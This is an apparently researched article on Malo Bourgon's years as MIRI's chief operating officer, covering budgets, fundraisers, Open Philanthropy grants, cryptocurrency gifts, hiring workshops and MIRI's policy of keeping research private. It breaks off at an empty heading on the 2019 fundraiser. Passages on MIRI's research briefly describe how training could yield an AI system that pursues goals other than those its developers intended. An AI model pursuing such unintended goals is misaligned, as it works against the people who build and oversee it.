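# Malo Bourgon as chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: money, staff and growth, 2016 to 2023

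## Bourgon's job and MIRI's finances in 2016

Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer (COO) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2016 until 2023, when he became its chief executive. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. While Bourgon was COO, MIRI mainly researched AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Bourgon managed the organisation's money, operations staff, events and internal systems.

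Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a 2016 assessment by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, the staff in the early years mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the organisation took its present name and turned to technical research. When it opened its yearly appeal to donors in September 2016, MIRI employed seven technical research staff, had signed up two more and worked with six associates and interns (MIRI, 2016). Nate Soares, the executive director, argued in the appeal that some parts of the alignment problem suit neither companies nor universities, and that MIRI existed to work on those.

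The researchers planned to split their time about equally between two programmes. The older one, Agent Foundations, is mathematics about how an agent that is part of its world should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly describe an agent that stands outside the world, has unlimited time to compute and already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is not true of any real machine. For example, some digits of pi are so far along that nobody will ever calculate them. The definition of pi still determines their values, so ordinary probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. A machine that cannot do the calculation still has to assign some probability, and one in ten seems right, but the theory has no rule for arriving at that number. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty.

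Another Agent Foundations problem concerns machines that reason about programs like themselves, including a more capable successor they might build. Such a machine cannot simply prove that its successor's proofs are sound. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. In September 2016 MIRI's researchers released *Logical Induction*, a paper that gives a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI's newer programme, announced that May, dealt with systems developed from the machine learning methods of the time.

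### From analyst to chief operating officer

Bourgon studied electrical, software and systems engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He was interested in climate change, and for his master's degree he worked on a way to detect inefficient electric motors while they run. He joined MIRI in 2012, shortly after finishing the degree, and became a program management analyst. Soares announced his promotion to COO in a post for MIRI, calling him the longest-standing team member after Yudkowsky. Issa Rice's wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the announcement to 30 March 2016, citing Soares's post.

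Soares wrote that Luke Muehlhauser, the previous executive director, had supplied the vision and planning, and that Bourgon had done most of the implementation. By then Bourgon had built nearly every system and piece of software in use at MIRI, alone or with Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph who also worked there. He coordinated the first research workshops and set up the recruitment pipeline that MIRI was still using in 2016. He worked out the visa process that let MIRI hire from overseas, including the researchers Benya Fallenstein and Katja Grace. He also standardised document production, ran a volunteer programme that was no longer active, and designed the fundraising software, including live graphs that showed donors a campaign's progress. Soares was praising someone he had just promoted, but most of his claims are specific, and there are public numbers for one of them.

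SV Gives was a 24-hour online giving event for Silicon Valley nonprofits on 6 May 2014. Soares credited Bourgon with developing MIRI's strategy for the day and leading its execution. According to the LessWrong post *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving*, published before the event, the organisers offered $2,000 every hour to the organisation with the most individual donors in that hour. The minimum gift was $10 and people could give as often as they liked, so one person could count as a donor in all 24 hours for $240. MIRI's plan relied on supporters abroad to win the hours when North America was asleep.

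MIRI won $42,000 by taking 21 of the 24 hourly prizes, according to another LessWrong post, *MIRI Donation Collaboration Station Redux The Final Push*. It missed the largest prize, $250,000 worth of hardware, software and consulting from Microsoft. The post's early estimate for the day was about $110,000, well below the $171,575 in donations and prizes that Soares later reported. At least $61,330 of Soares's figure came from outside MIRI's usual donors. Microsoft (2014) reported that the whole event raised $8,000,833 for 674 nonprofits, an average of about $11,900 each. MIRI took in roughly fourteen times that average, though its total includes prize money and the event's total may not.

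Soares had become executive director only at the start of June 2015. In *Introductions*, his note introducing himself to supporters, Soares (2015) wrote that he had been a research fellow for a little over a year and had written a dozen papers in that time. With a researcher in charge, MIRI needed someone else to run the office, and Bourgon's 2016 promotion made that arrangement formal. As second-in-command, Bourgon supervised the operations team, planned events, managed the finances and oversaw internal systems. He also helped Soares with strategy and outreach, and had begun to represent MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organisations, government agencies and AI companies. Soares expected the promotion to give him more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. When MIRI announced Bourgon's move to chief executive in 2023, it described the same split as long-standing, with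 Soares responsible for high-level strategy and research and Bourgon for much of the day-to-day running.

Fundraising belonged partly to Soares's job and partly to Bourgon's. In 2016 Soares still wrote the appeal to donors and referred in it to "my growth expectations", so that year's targets were his at least as much as Bourgon's.

The operations team grew a little after the promotion. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced two administrative hires, Aaron Silverbook as office manager and Colm Ó Riain as communications and development strategist. Bourgon was also co-chairing a committee of an ethics initiative at IEEE, the engineers' professional association, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). He told supporters that October that his biggest mistake of the year was delegating too little after becoming COO. Some operations projects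 were delayed by a few months because they were waiting for him, and he finished MIRI's review of 2015 much later than he would have liked. He also thought the operations team was already almost large enough to support a research staff about twice as large as MIRI's, and he expected most of the next hires to be researchers.

### Reserves and runway

Whether MIRI could make those hires depended on its reserves, the money it had in hand, and its runway, how long those reserves would last at the planned rate of spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $2.4 million in the bank and spends $1.2 million a year, which gives it a runway of two years. If it hires three researchers who each cost $150,000 a year in salary, taxes and office space, its annual spending rises to $1.65 million and its runway drops to about seventeen months, even before it pays the first new salary.

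This matters most when the main cost is salaries. A laboratory short of money can put off buying equipment, but a researcher who has left a job or moved countries expects to be paid next year as well. MIRI's income came largely from people who decided each year whether to give. Of its roughly $1.6 million in revenue in 2015, $960,000 came from two fundraisers, $467,000 from other donations and only $167,000 from grants. If MIRI hired someone after a good year and donations then fell, it would have to pay the salary from reserves.

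MIRI's spending had been rising quickly. It gave its budget as $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. The 2016 figure was slightly below plan because MIRI had hired fewer researchers than expected. Soares projected a budget of $2 million to $2.2 million for 2017 and estimated the runway at about 14 months. Those figures imply reserves of $2.3 million to $2.6 million, consistent with the $2.4 million to $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy recorded when it reviewed MIRI's budget that year.

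MIRI's long-term goal was to have 13 to 17 technical research staff, an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million, and two years' spending in reserve. That reserve would be $6 million to $8 million, around three times what MIRI had. After reaching this goal, MIRI would probably stop growing.

### Open Philanthropy's half-million dollars

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It estimated that this would close much of the funding gap and pay for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Good Ventures' page on the grant, dates the award to August 2016.

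Open Philanthropy chose the smaller sum because of its doubts about Agent Foundations, MIRI's research agenda. MIRI had sent in five recent papers or results that it thought noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written ones. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was a paper on self-verifying proof software. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was comparable to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.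 Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged gaps in its review. Logical induction, which MIRI's staff considered their strongest result, had not yet been written up as a paper, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. The sample leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Nobody examined the machine learning programme closely because it had barely begun. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the adviser most inclined to see value in the work.

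Open Philanthropy decided to give something partly because of these doubts about its own verdict. It also expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others did, and wanted to pay for the considerable time that senior staff had put into the review. It wrote that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and it chose one close to what it expected to offer good academic researchers. Its other reservations were about undiplomatic communication, some unprofessional behaviour, and little contact with academia and machine learning practice. Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator, had also questioned the staff about management, staffing and budgets, which were Bourgon's responsibility. None of the published reservations was about how MIRI handled its money.

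Soares replied in the grant announcement that MIRI (2016) published on 6 September. He called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable, and said he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to settle. But he objected to their dismissal of two papers on logical uncertainty as unimportant, saying that those papers had led directly to logical induction. If the reviewers could not foresee that result, he wrote, MIRI had perhaps explained itself badly, or the papers alone did not give them enough to judge by. His argument is somewhat persuasive about the two papers, but it does not address the larger doubt about whether solving such problems would make AI safer.

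For the budget, $500,000 was about a quarter of a year's spending. Together with a $300,000 gift from the data scientist Blake Borgeson, it let Soares talk of doubling the research team again, provided other donors kept giving as they had in 2015. It was weak security for permanent salaries, though. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewal after a year but warned that it was unlikely to go on renewing two or three years out without a stronger case for the research. (It did renew in 2017, when Open Philanthropy raised the grant to $3.75 million over three years.)

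### The 2016 fundraiser

In earlier years MIRI had run a summer and a winter fundraiser. In 2016 it tried a single one, from 16 September to 31 October, partly to reduce the staff time spent on fundraising. Soares set three targets, which his other assumptions help explain. He expected the fundraiser to bring in four-fifths of the year's donations. He also thought Open Philanthropy was likely to renew its $500,000, and was waiting for a last $80,000 from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

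| Fundraiser target | Implied donations over the year | With $580,000 in expected grants | Against a 2017 budget of $2–2.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 (basic) | $0.94 million | $1.52 million | $0.5–0.7 million short |
| $1,000,000 (growth) | $1.25 million | $1.83 million | $0.2–0.4 million short |
| $1,250,000 (stretch) | $1.56 million | $2.14 million | roughly level |

At the basic target, then, MIRI would be covering part of its spending from reserves. This fits what MIRI told donors, which was that the basic target allowed growth with some caution. The growth target allowed MIRI to take more risks in hiring, but its runway might fall below a year if hiring went faster than planned, a risk that only the stretch target removed.

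The fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about 79 percent of its basic target of $750,000, and nearly half of the money came in the final week. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), published in November, suggested that many donors who usually gave in winter might be waiting for the end of the year, or that support might really be falling. The donor database weakly supported the first explanation. Revenue for the year stood at $1.23 million without the Open Philanthropy grant, although MIRI had told Open Philanthropy to expect $1.6 million to $2 million by year's end. With the grant, it came to $1.73 million, slightly less than the year's expenses.

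MIRI's hiring plans depended on which explanation proved right. It had more promising candidates than it could afford to take on for three-month trials, and it estimated that each extra $75,000 a year would pay for about one more trial over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five. If late donors filled the gap, MIRI could treat its income as stable and use new donations to hire researchers fairly quickly. Otherwise, it would have to build a longer runway before the team grew much.

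By 22 December, late donors had made up the missing $160,000, and MIRI told supporters that it could now seriously consider growing faster over the next couple of years. It still lacked the money to try out all the researchers it wanted to.

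## Cryptocurrency gifts and the hiring drive, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 MIRI dropped its plan to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers. It had begun several engineering-heavy alignment projects alongside Agent Foundations, and these projects needed good programmers to help build and test ideas. Such programmers are easier to find than mathematicians who can do original research with little direction. In MIRI's December appeal (MIRI 2017), Bourgon wrote that MIRI did not expect to run out of important work for capable researchers and engineers. He set a goal of adding about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers.

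### The plan and its three targets

Bourgon forecast that spending would rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. He also wanted an 18-month runway at the start of 2019. Earlier appeals had aimed for twelve months, which he now thought too short for a larger organisation. He tied each fundraising target to a rate of hiring:

- With $625,000, MIRI could hire as planned in 2018 but would probably have to slow down or stop in 2019.
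- With $850,000, it could carry out the whole two-year plan and roughly double its research staff.
- With $1.25 million, it could hire about twice as fast, or pay new researchers more.

The middle target follows from assumptions Bourgon published. He expected existing reserves and the next instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant to leave about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, or roughly $2.6 million at $3.5 million a year. Eighteen months of runway would take $5.25 million, so other donors had to supply about another $2.6 million by the start of 2019. Bourgon assumed that a third of this, close to $850,000, would arrive during the current fundraiser. He left out large surprise gifts because he thought it unwise to count on them. He also told long-time supporters that, with MIRI's reserves in better shape, this might be a good year to consider giving to other projects.

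Open Philanthropy's instalment came from the three-year, $3.75 million grant it had awarded in October 2017. It gave so much more than in 2016 for two main reasons. A machine learning researcher whom at least one of its close advisers rated as outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

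The grant paid $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI had conservatively estimated it could usefully spend. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the grant also depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's budget because doing so would leave the organisation too dependent on one funder. MIRI's spending soon exceeded this estimate, and by 2018 the annual instalment covered only a third of it. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years from 2019, for work that included workshops and internships.

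### The gifts of 2017

The first large unexpected gift came on 30 May 2017, when an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a computer network with its own digital currency called ether, gave MIRI $1.01 million. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced the gift. Counting that money and Open Philanthropy's first instalment, MIRI had passed its $3 million goal for 2017 before the December fundraiser began.

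The fundraiser then brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. MIRI received 66 percent of the money in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether, whose prices were rising fast. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, gave ether worth $763,970, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin. The professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match donations to MIRI up to $300,000, and donors reached the cap within two weeks. In its later review of the year, MIRI put Buterin's gift at $764,970 and the poker players' at $295,899. MIRI did not have a larger fundraiser until December 2025, when it raised $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

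Buterin, Calderon and the poker players together gave 57 percent of the total. But a third of the money, about $850,000, was not cryptocurrency, and the target for the full hiring plan was also $850,000. Some of those donors may have given only because of the match, but by Bourgon's figures MIRI could have afforded ten hires without the cryptocurrency boom.

MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, about 42 percent of it in cryptocurrency. Bourgon pointed out that the remaining $3.4 million was one and a half times what MIRI had raised in 2016, but most of that increase came from a larger payment by Open Philanthropy. Without Open Philanthropy or cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $2.1 million in 2017, compared with about $1.8 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant. Its ordinary support was growing, but much more slowly than the total.

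MIRI's net assets rose from $3.1 million to $7.6 million during 2017, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The year-end total was within the range of MIRI's long-term target for reserves, but MIRI did not yet have the larger team those reserves were meant to support.

In 2018, a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave MIRI $1.02 million through a fund that let Canadians claim tax relief on such donations. *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018), from Rethink Charity, the organisation behind the fund, confirms a donation of 1.35 million Canadian dollars. Colm Ó Riain had set up several such channels for donors outside the United States. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, gave $488,994 that year, mainly to improve staff productivity and the running of MIRI.

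### The 2018 fundraiser

Bourgon based the next appeal on a simpler rule, that MIRI should raise enough each year to pay for the following year. In November, MIRI (2018) published his estimate that 2019 would cost between $4.4 million and $5.5 million, most likely $4.8 million, excluding the one-off cost of new offices. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million since January, so the two targets were $500,000, the amount still needed for the most likely budget, and $1.2 million, the amount needed for the highest. Another $100,000 would have covered the lowest budget, but Bourgon thought that publishing such a small target would mislead donors.

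Bourgon's estimate came from a model that combined a range for each main category of spending. Nearly all the uncertainty came from the number of researchers MIRI would hire. He warned that the model treated the categories as independent, although recruitment and office costs are likely to be high in a year of heavy hiring. He also warned that it did not account for MIRI probably spending more if it raised more. Both weaknesses would tend to make the top of the range too low.

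The fundraiser brought in $951,817 from 348 donors, according to Ó Riain's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* for MIRI. (The appeal page gives a slightly lower final count of $946,981 from 345 donors.) The total was well above the first target but short of the second. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and holders of cryptocurrency supplied only about 6 percent of the money. Matching schemes supplied about 37 percent. The largest was another poker players' campaign, which matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI. Facebook also offered to match donations on Giving Tuesday, a charity event held on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving. Its $7 million pool ran out within 16 seconds, by which time eleven MIRI supporters had made 20 donations worth $40,072.

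A smaller scheme, run by a company called WeTrust, used an unusual formula. Most matching campaigns add a dollar for each dollar given, so a rich donor attracts more matching money than a crowd of small ones. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed taking the square root of each person's gift, adding up the roots and squaring the sum. The result is what the charity should receive, and the sponsor pays the difference between that and the gifts themselves:

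- One donor gives $16: (√16)² = $16, so the sponsor adds nothing.
- Sixteen donors give $1 each: (16 × √1)² = $256, so the sponsor adds $240.

The economic argument for the formula is that people give too little to things that benefit many others, because each donor counts only their own share of the benefit. The more widely the benefit is spread, the more the sponsor has to add to correct for this. A sponsor with limited money can pay a fixed fraction of the match, and projects with many donors will still have an advantage.

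A large gift also makes later small gifts more valuable. If one person has given $16 and another gives $1, the total rises from $16 to (4 + 1)² = $25, so the extra dollar adds $9. This probably explains how large donations could produce a 450 percent match on the minimum gift of 0.1 ether, which had puzzled some of MIRI's supporters.

MIRI was one of 18 charities in the campaign. It received 64 qualifying donations worth about 148 ether, while the runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 worth about 24. An ordinary match would have given MIRI about six times as much as the Lupus Foundation. The published formula would have given it nearly nineteen times as much if all donations to a given charity were the same size. MIRI received over 91 percent of the matching pool. As at SV Gives in 2014, it did well because its supporters studied the rules and many of them donated. Buterin and colleagues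 assumed that donors act independently, and acknowledged that coordination could distort the results. MIRI received only about $31,000 from the campaign, including the donations.

### What the extra money bought

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million more than Bourgon had forecast. In his review of the year, he listed recruitment as the largest extra cost, followed by the new office and then pay rises.

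MIRI spent much of its recruitment money on AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of all-expenses-paid workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Programmers and computer scientists spent several days discussing the dangers of AI and learning about work at MIRI and elsewhere, while MIRI got to know them as possible hires. MIRI held the first workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year. One participant joined the staff full-time, four became interns, and about ten more seemed to have a good chance of joining within a year. Others joined different AI safety organisations.

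MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. Higher wages helped it attract engineers who had other well-paid offers. Another $54,000, from a $150,000 Open Philanthropy grant specifically for retraining, went to two people who were retraining for alignment research. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, later became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI.

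MIRI spent about $300,000 to secure, renovate and furnish its new office. It had few choices in Berkeley when it needed to move. The best option became available on 1 November 2018, but MIRI could not move in until early January, so it paid to hold the space until then. The office had an open layout, which other prospective tenants liked but MIRI's researchers did not need, so MIRI had to pay for the alterations itself. Bourgon thought that on his original budget MIRI would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse. The rest of the overspend included higher legal costs for staff visas.

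Some employees had earlier asked for low salaries to save MIRI money, and Bourgon raised pay for some of them. MIRI also became more willing to pay market rates for senior engineers. The most prominent was Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, whom MIRI paid $428,513 in 2019, according to its tax filing. Bourgon earned $98,138 that year.

Several colleagues shared the recruiting. Blake Borgeson, one of the large donors of 2016, helped MIRI expand its hiring in 2017, drawing on his experience as co-founder and chief technology officer of the biotechnology company Recursion Pharmaceuticals. He joined the board in 2018. Ó Riain became head of growth that year, responsible for fundraising and recruitment strategy. Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer whom MIRI had hired as a researcher, was the contact for job applicants and people who wanted to attend the workshops,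 and he chose who received the retraining grants. MIRI also put Aaron Silverbook in charge of operations (MIRI, 2018), which fits Bourgon's admission two years earlier that he had delegated too little.

### Hiring and spending against the forecasts

Hiring began slowly. In November 2018, a year into the two-year plan, Bourgon counted two new research staff and still thought ten was possible, though ambitious. His later review listed three additions for 2018: Kmett; Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had come through an AIRCS workshop; and James Payor, who had spent three years at a software startup. By then he had lowered his forecast to between six and eight by the end of 2019.

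MIRI reached the top of that range. In December, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20. One of the 20 was on a six-month trial. The new staff included Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern. Most hires and job trials now came from the AIRCS workshops.

The spending forecasts were much less accurate, except in the first year.

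| Year | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Actual spending (MIRI) | Actual spending (tax filing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2–2.2 million (September 2016) | $2.1–2.5 million (April 2017) | just under $2.1 million | $2.12 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017) | about $3.5 million (November 2018) | just over $3.75 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017) | $4.4–5.5 million (November 2018) | around $6 million | $6.05 million |

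The two sets of results differ partly because of accounting rules. For example, Bourgon's figure for 2018 includes the full cost of renovating an office, while formal accounts spread it over several years.

MIRI's spending in 2017 was at the low end of its April forecast, mainly because the researchers on its machine learning programme left for other projects. In 2018 it spent more than forecast, and about $250,000 of the excess appeared after Bourgon's revised estimate in late November. Spending in 2019 exceeded the top of his range, as the weaknesses in his model would suggest. Bourgon said that MIRI had revised its estimates internally early in 2019 and that spending was in line with the higher end of the revised estimates.

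Bourgon said MIRI overspent in 2018 because donors gave far more than he had expected and MIRI found more good uses for the money than he had expected. The first reason is plainly right, since the extra spending followed the extra income and he could say where most of it went. There is weaker evidence for his claim that MIRI turned the surprise income into valuable work cost-effectively.

Bourgon's 2017 plan allowed for about $1.6 million of extra annual spending by 2019 in return for ten hires, or $160,000 each. Spending actually rose by about $3.9 million, and MIRI had eight more researchers, which comes to nearly $500,000 each. The increase also paid for workshops, interns, operations staff, a larger office and better pay for existing employees, so this figure is not the cost of a researcher, but growth was still far more expensive than Bourgon had planned. MIRI had also raised twice the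 amount that was supposed to let it hire about twice as fast, and it still hired slightly more slowly than in the ordinary plan, so money was evidently not what limited hiring.

The best defence of the spending is that MIRI's main difficulty was finding suitable people, and the workshops helped it do that. They became its main source of recruits, and it might have hired far fewer than eight people without them. Some participants also went on to other organisations, which MIRI's headcount doesn't show. It is harder to judge whether the larger team produced better research, because MIRI kept most of its new results private. In 2020 Bourgon reported less concrete progress on the newer projects than MIRI had expected.

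The surprise gifts also left MIRI with a larger payroll to meet every year. In 2019 MIRI spent $1.3 million more than it took in, and its December fundraiser raised $601,120 of its $1 million goal, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). Some donors told Ó Riain they were waiting for the price of ether to recover. Buterin and the anonymous donor of May 2017 did not give again until 2021.

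## Paying for unpublished research, 2018 to 2020

The donors who paid for MIRI's expansion could read very little of what its new staff produced. In November 2018, a few days before that year's fundraiser began, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research results private. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new research and gave the reasons for the policy. Colleagues wrote parts of the text, and Soares endorsed all of it. Bourgon's job was to budget for the research and report on it to donors.

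### The projects begun in 2017

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. A program starts with a large set of random numbers, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the system may work very well, but nobody designed its inner workings or fully understands them. Soares thought that a highly capable system built this way would be too opaque to align. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans like ice cream and use birth control. Training an AI for one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues something else.

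In the most ambitious of MIRI's new projects, researchers looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. In other projects, they tried to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a way people could follow, and ran software experiments on alignment problems. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell and often used type theory, a branch of logic that helps programmers rule out whole classes of mistakes before a program runs. Soares said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

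Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. When he was ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he had resolved the puzzle by learning concepts that mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out. He believed that people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. Resolving such confusion need not lead to a useful program, and he expected most outsiders to see the work as academic. He admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments for the time being.

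Agent Foundations had the same purpose, but it needed mathematicians whose taste in problems closely matched MIRI's. For the new projects, Soares wanted people as capable as a top Google programmer, but they did not need a doctorate, training in machine learning or research experience.

In his appeal to donors that month, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was hiring for Agent Foundations much more slowly, generally from people it already knew through online forums, local groups, visits and its summer fellows programme (MIRI (2018)). The programme attracted plenty of interest, with over 170 applicants for 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 the year before. These applicants could also study published problems and discuss them with MIRI's researchers online. MIRI depended more on its AIRCS workshops to interest and assess engineers, because they could not look at the new projects before applying.

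### Nondisclosed by default

Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", results stayed internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. One reason was that a good theory of how to build alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict:

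- Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It guarantees that errors stay within known limits, but it does nothing to speed up ordinary computing. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should publish them as widely as possible.
- Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the development of machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, publishing them might do harm.

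It could take years to find out which comparison fitted a particular result, so Soares favoured long delays.

This argument is weaker if advanced AI is close. Soares accepted that if deep learning was about to produce it, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how people built it. Yet he also defended the policy by saying that MIRI was in a hurry. The two positions are compatible, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left and he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short. But they assume different futures, and publishing is most dangerous if advanced AI is far off, when MIRI would also have the most time to explain itself.

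Soares also thought that secrecy helped researchers think. Some avoided pursuing promising ideas because they felt they had to consider the dangers before telling anyone. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, researchers reported thinking more freely and taking their discussions further. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only if MIRI wanted to publish it. The evidence for this was the researchers' own impressions, including his own.

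Finally, writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted they would gain much from half-formed ideas. He said he had solved the original version of one of MIRI's best-known problems, how a machine can trust a successor like itself, but was not spending much time writing papers.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, and help people working on the same problems elsewhere. It would also make it harder to raise money, because donors could not tell whether the work was worth supporting. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. One change since then was that MIRI was no longer so short of money, so the large gifts and grants of 2017 had helped make the policy possible.

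MIRI was already secretive inside its own office before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many colleagues had worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, whom Taylor did not name, and the executive could put people with similar projects in touch.

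Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He did not mention the rule about asking colleagues. Such a rule would have hindered the free exchange among colleagues that he gave as a benefit of the 2018 policy, so MIRI had either relaxed it by then or was losing part of that benefit.

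### Reporting on work donors could not see

Before the policy, MIRI had begun publishing yearly predictions of its research progress. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, took over the predictions from Soares and divided the research into five categories, as MIRI explained in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). A year later Garrabrant scored what MIRI had published in each category, and Bourgon included the scores in MIRI's review of 2018. A score of 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak to modest, and 3 meant modest.

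| Category | Main question | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when it is part of the world it acts on? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent trust a successor or helper? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent's parts avoid working against each other? | 2 | 2 |
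| Other | Work that cuts across the categories | 2 | 2 |

No category did better than predicted. Some of the shortfall was a matter of dates. For example, Garrabrant gave one result on world-models a 2 but counted it towards 2017, because the researchers had found it that year and only written it up in 2018. More importantly, MIRI had kept more of its work private than he had expected, so a low score could mean either that the researchers had achieved little or that they had not published what they achieved.

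Bourgon warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of MIRI's overall progress. He also announced that MIRI would make no predictions for 2019, because it was too hard to guess what it would disclose. This was a good reason to stop predicting published results, but MIRI could have scored its private research without describing it. Donors could then have seen whether the research was meeting expectations MIRI had set in advance, although they could not have checked the scores.

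Bourgon passed on the general impressions of MIRI's leaders. He described progress on the new projects in 2018 as steady and significant, though much slower than MIRI would have liked. In MIRI's 2019 appeal he quoted Soares, who said that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions. But Soares also said he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results reasonably soon. As an example of progress, he described realising that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three unnamed problems that had seemed unrelated. Bourgon planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

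Donors cannot tell from outside whether a secret project has found something important or produced nothing. Talented and sincere people can spend years on a mistake, especially when few outsiders can correct them. But if donors never pay for secret work, they pressure researchers to publish things that may be dangerous. Ó Riain reported that several donors had raised the problem with him. Some disagreed with the policy itself, and others said they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. He added that the same complaints had featured prominently in a 2019 review of alignment research.

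MIRI could offer these donors little beyond Soares's explanation and its published work. The main paper of 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, examined how training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the goal its developers intended. The paper was good evidence that MIRI employed capable people, but it revealed almost nothing about the private engineering projects, and Bourgon cautioned that the published work was not representative.

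Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either, since Open Philanthropy's advisers and Soares had read the same papers in 2016 and still disagreed about them, although the papers at least gave them something to debate.

### The 2019 fundraiser

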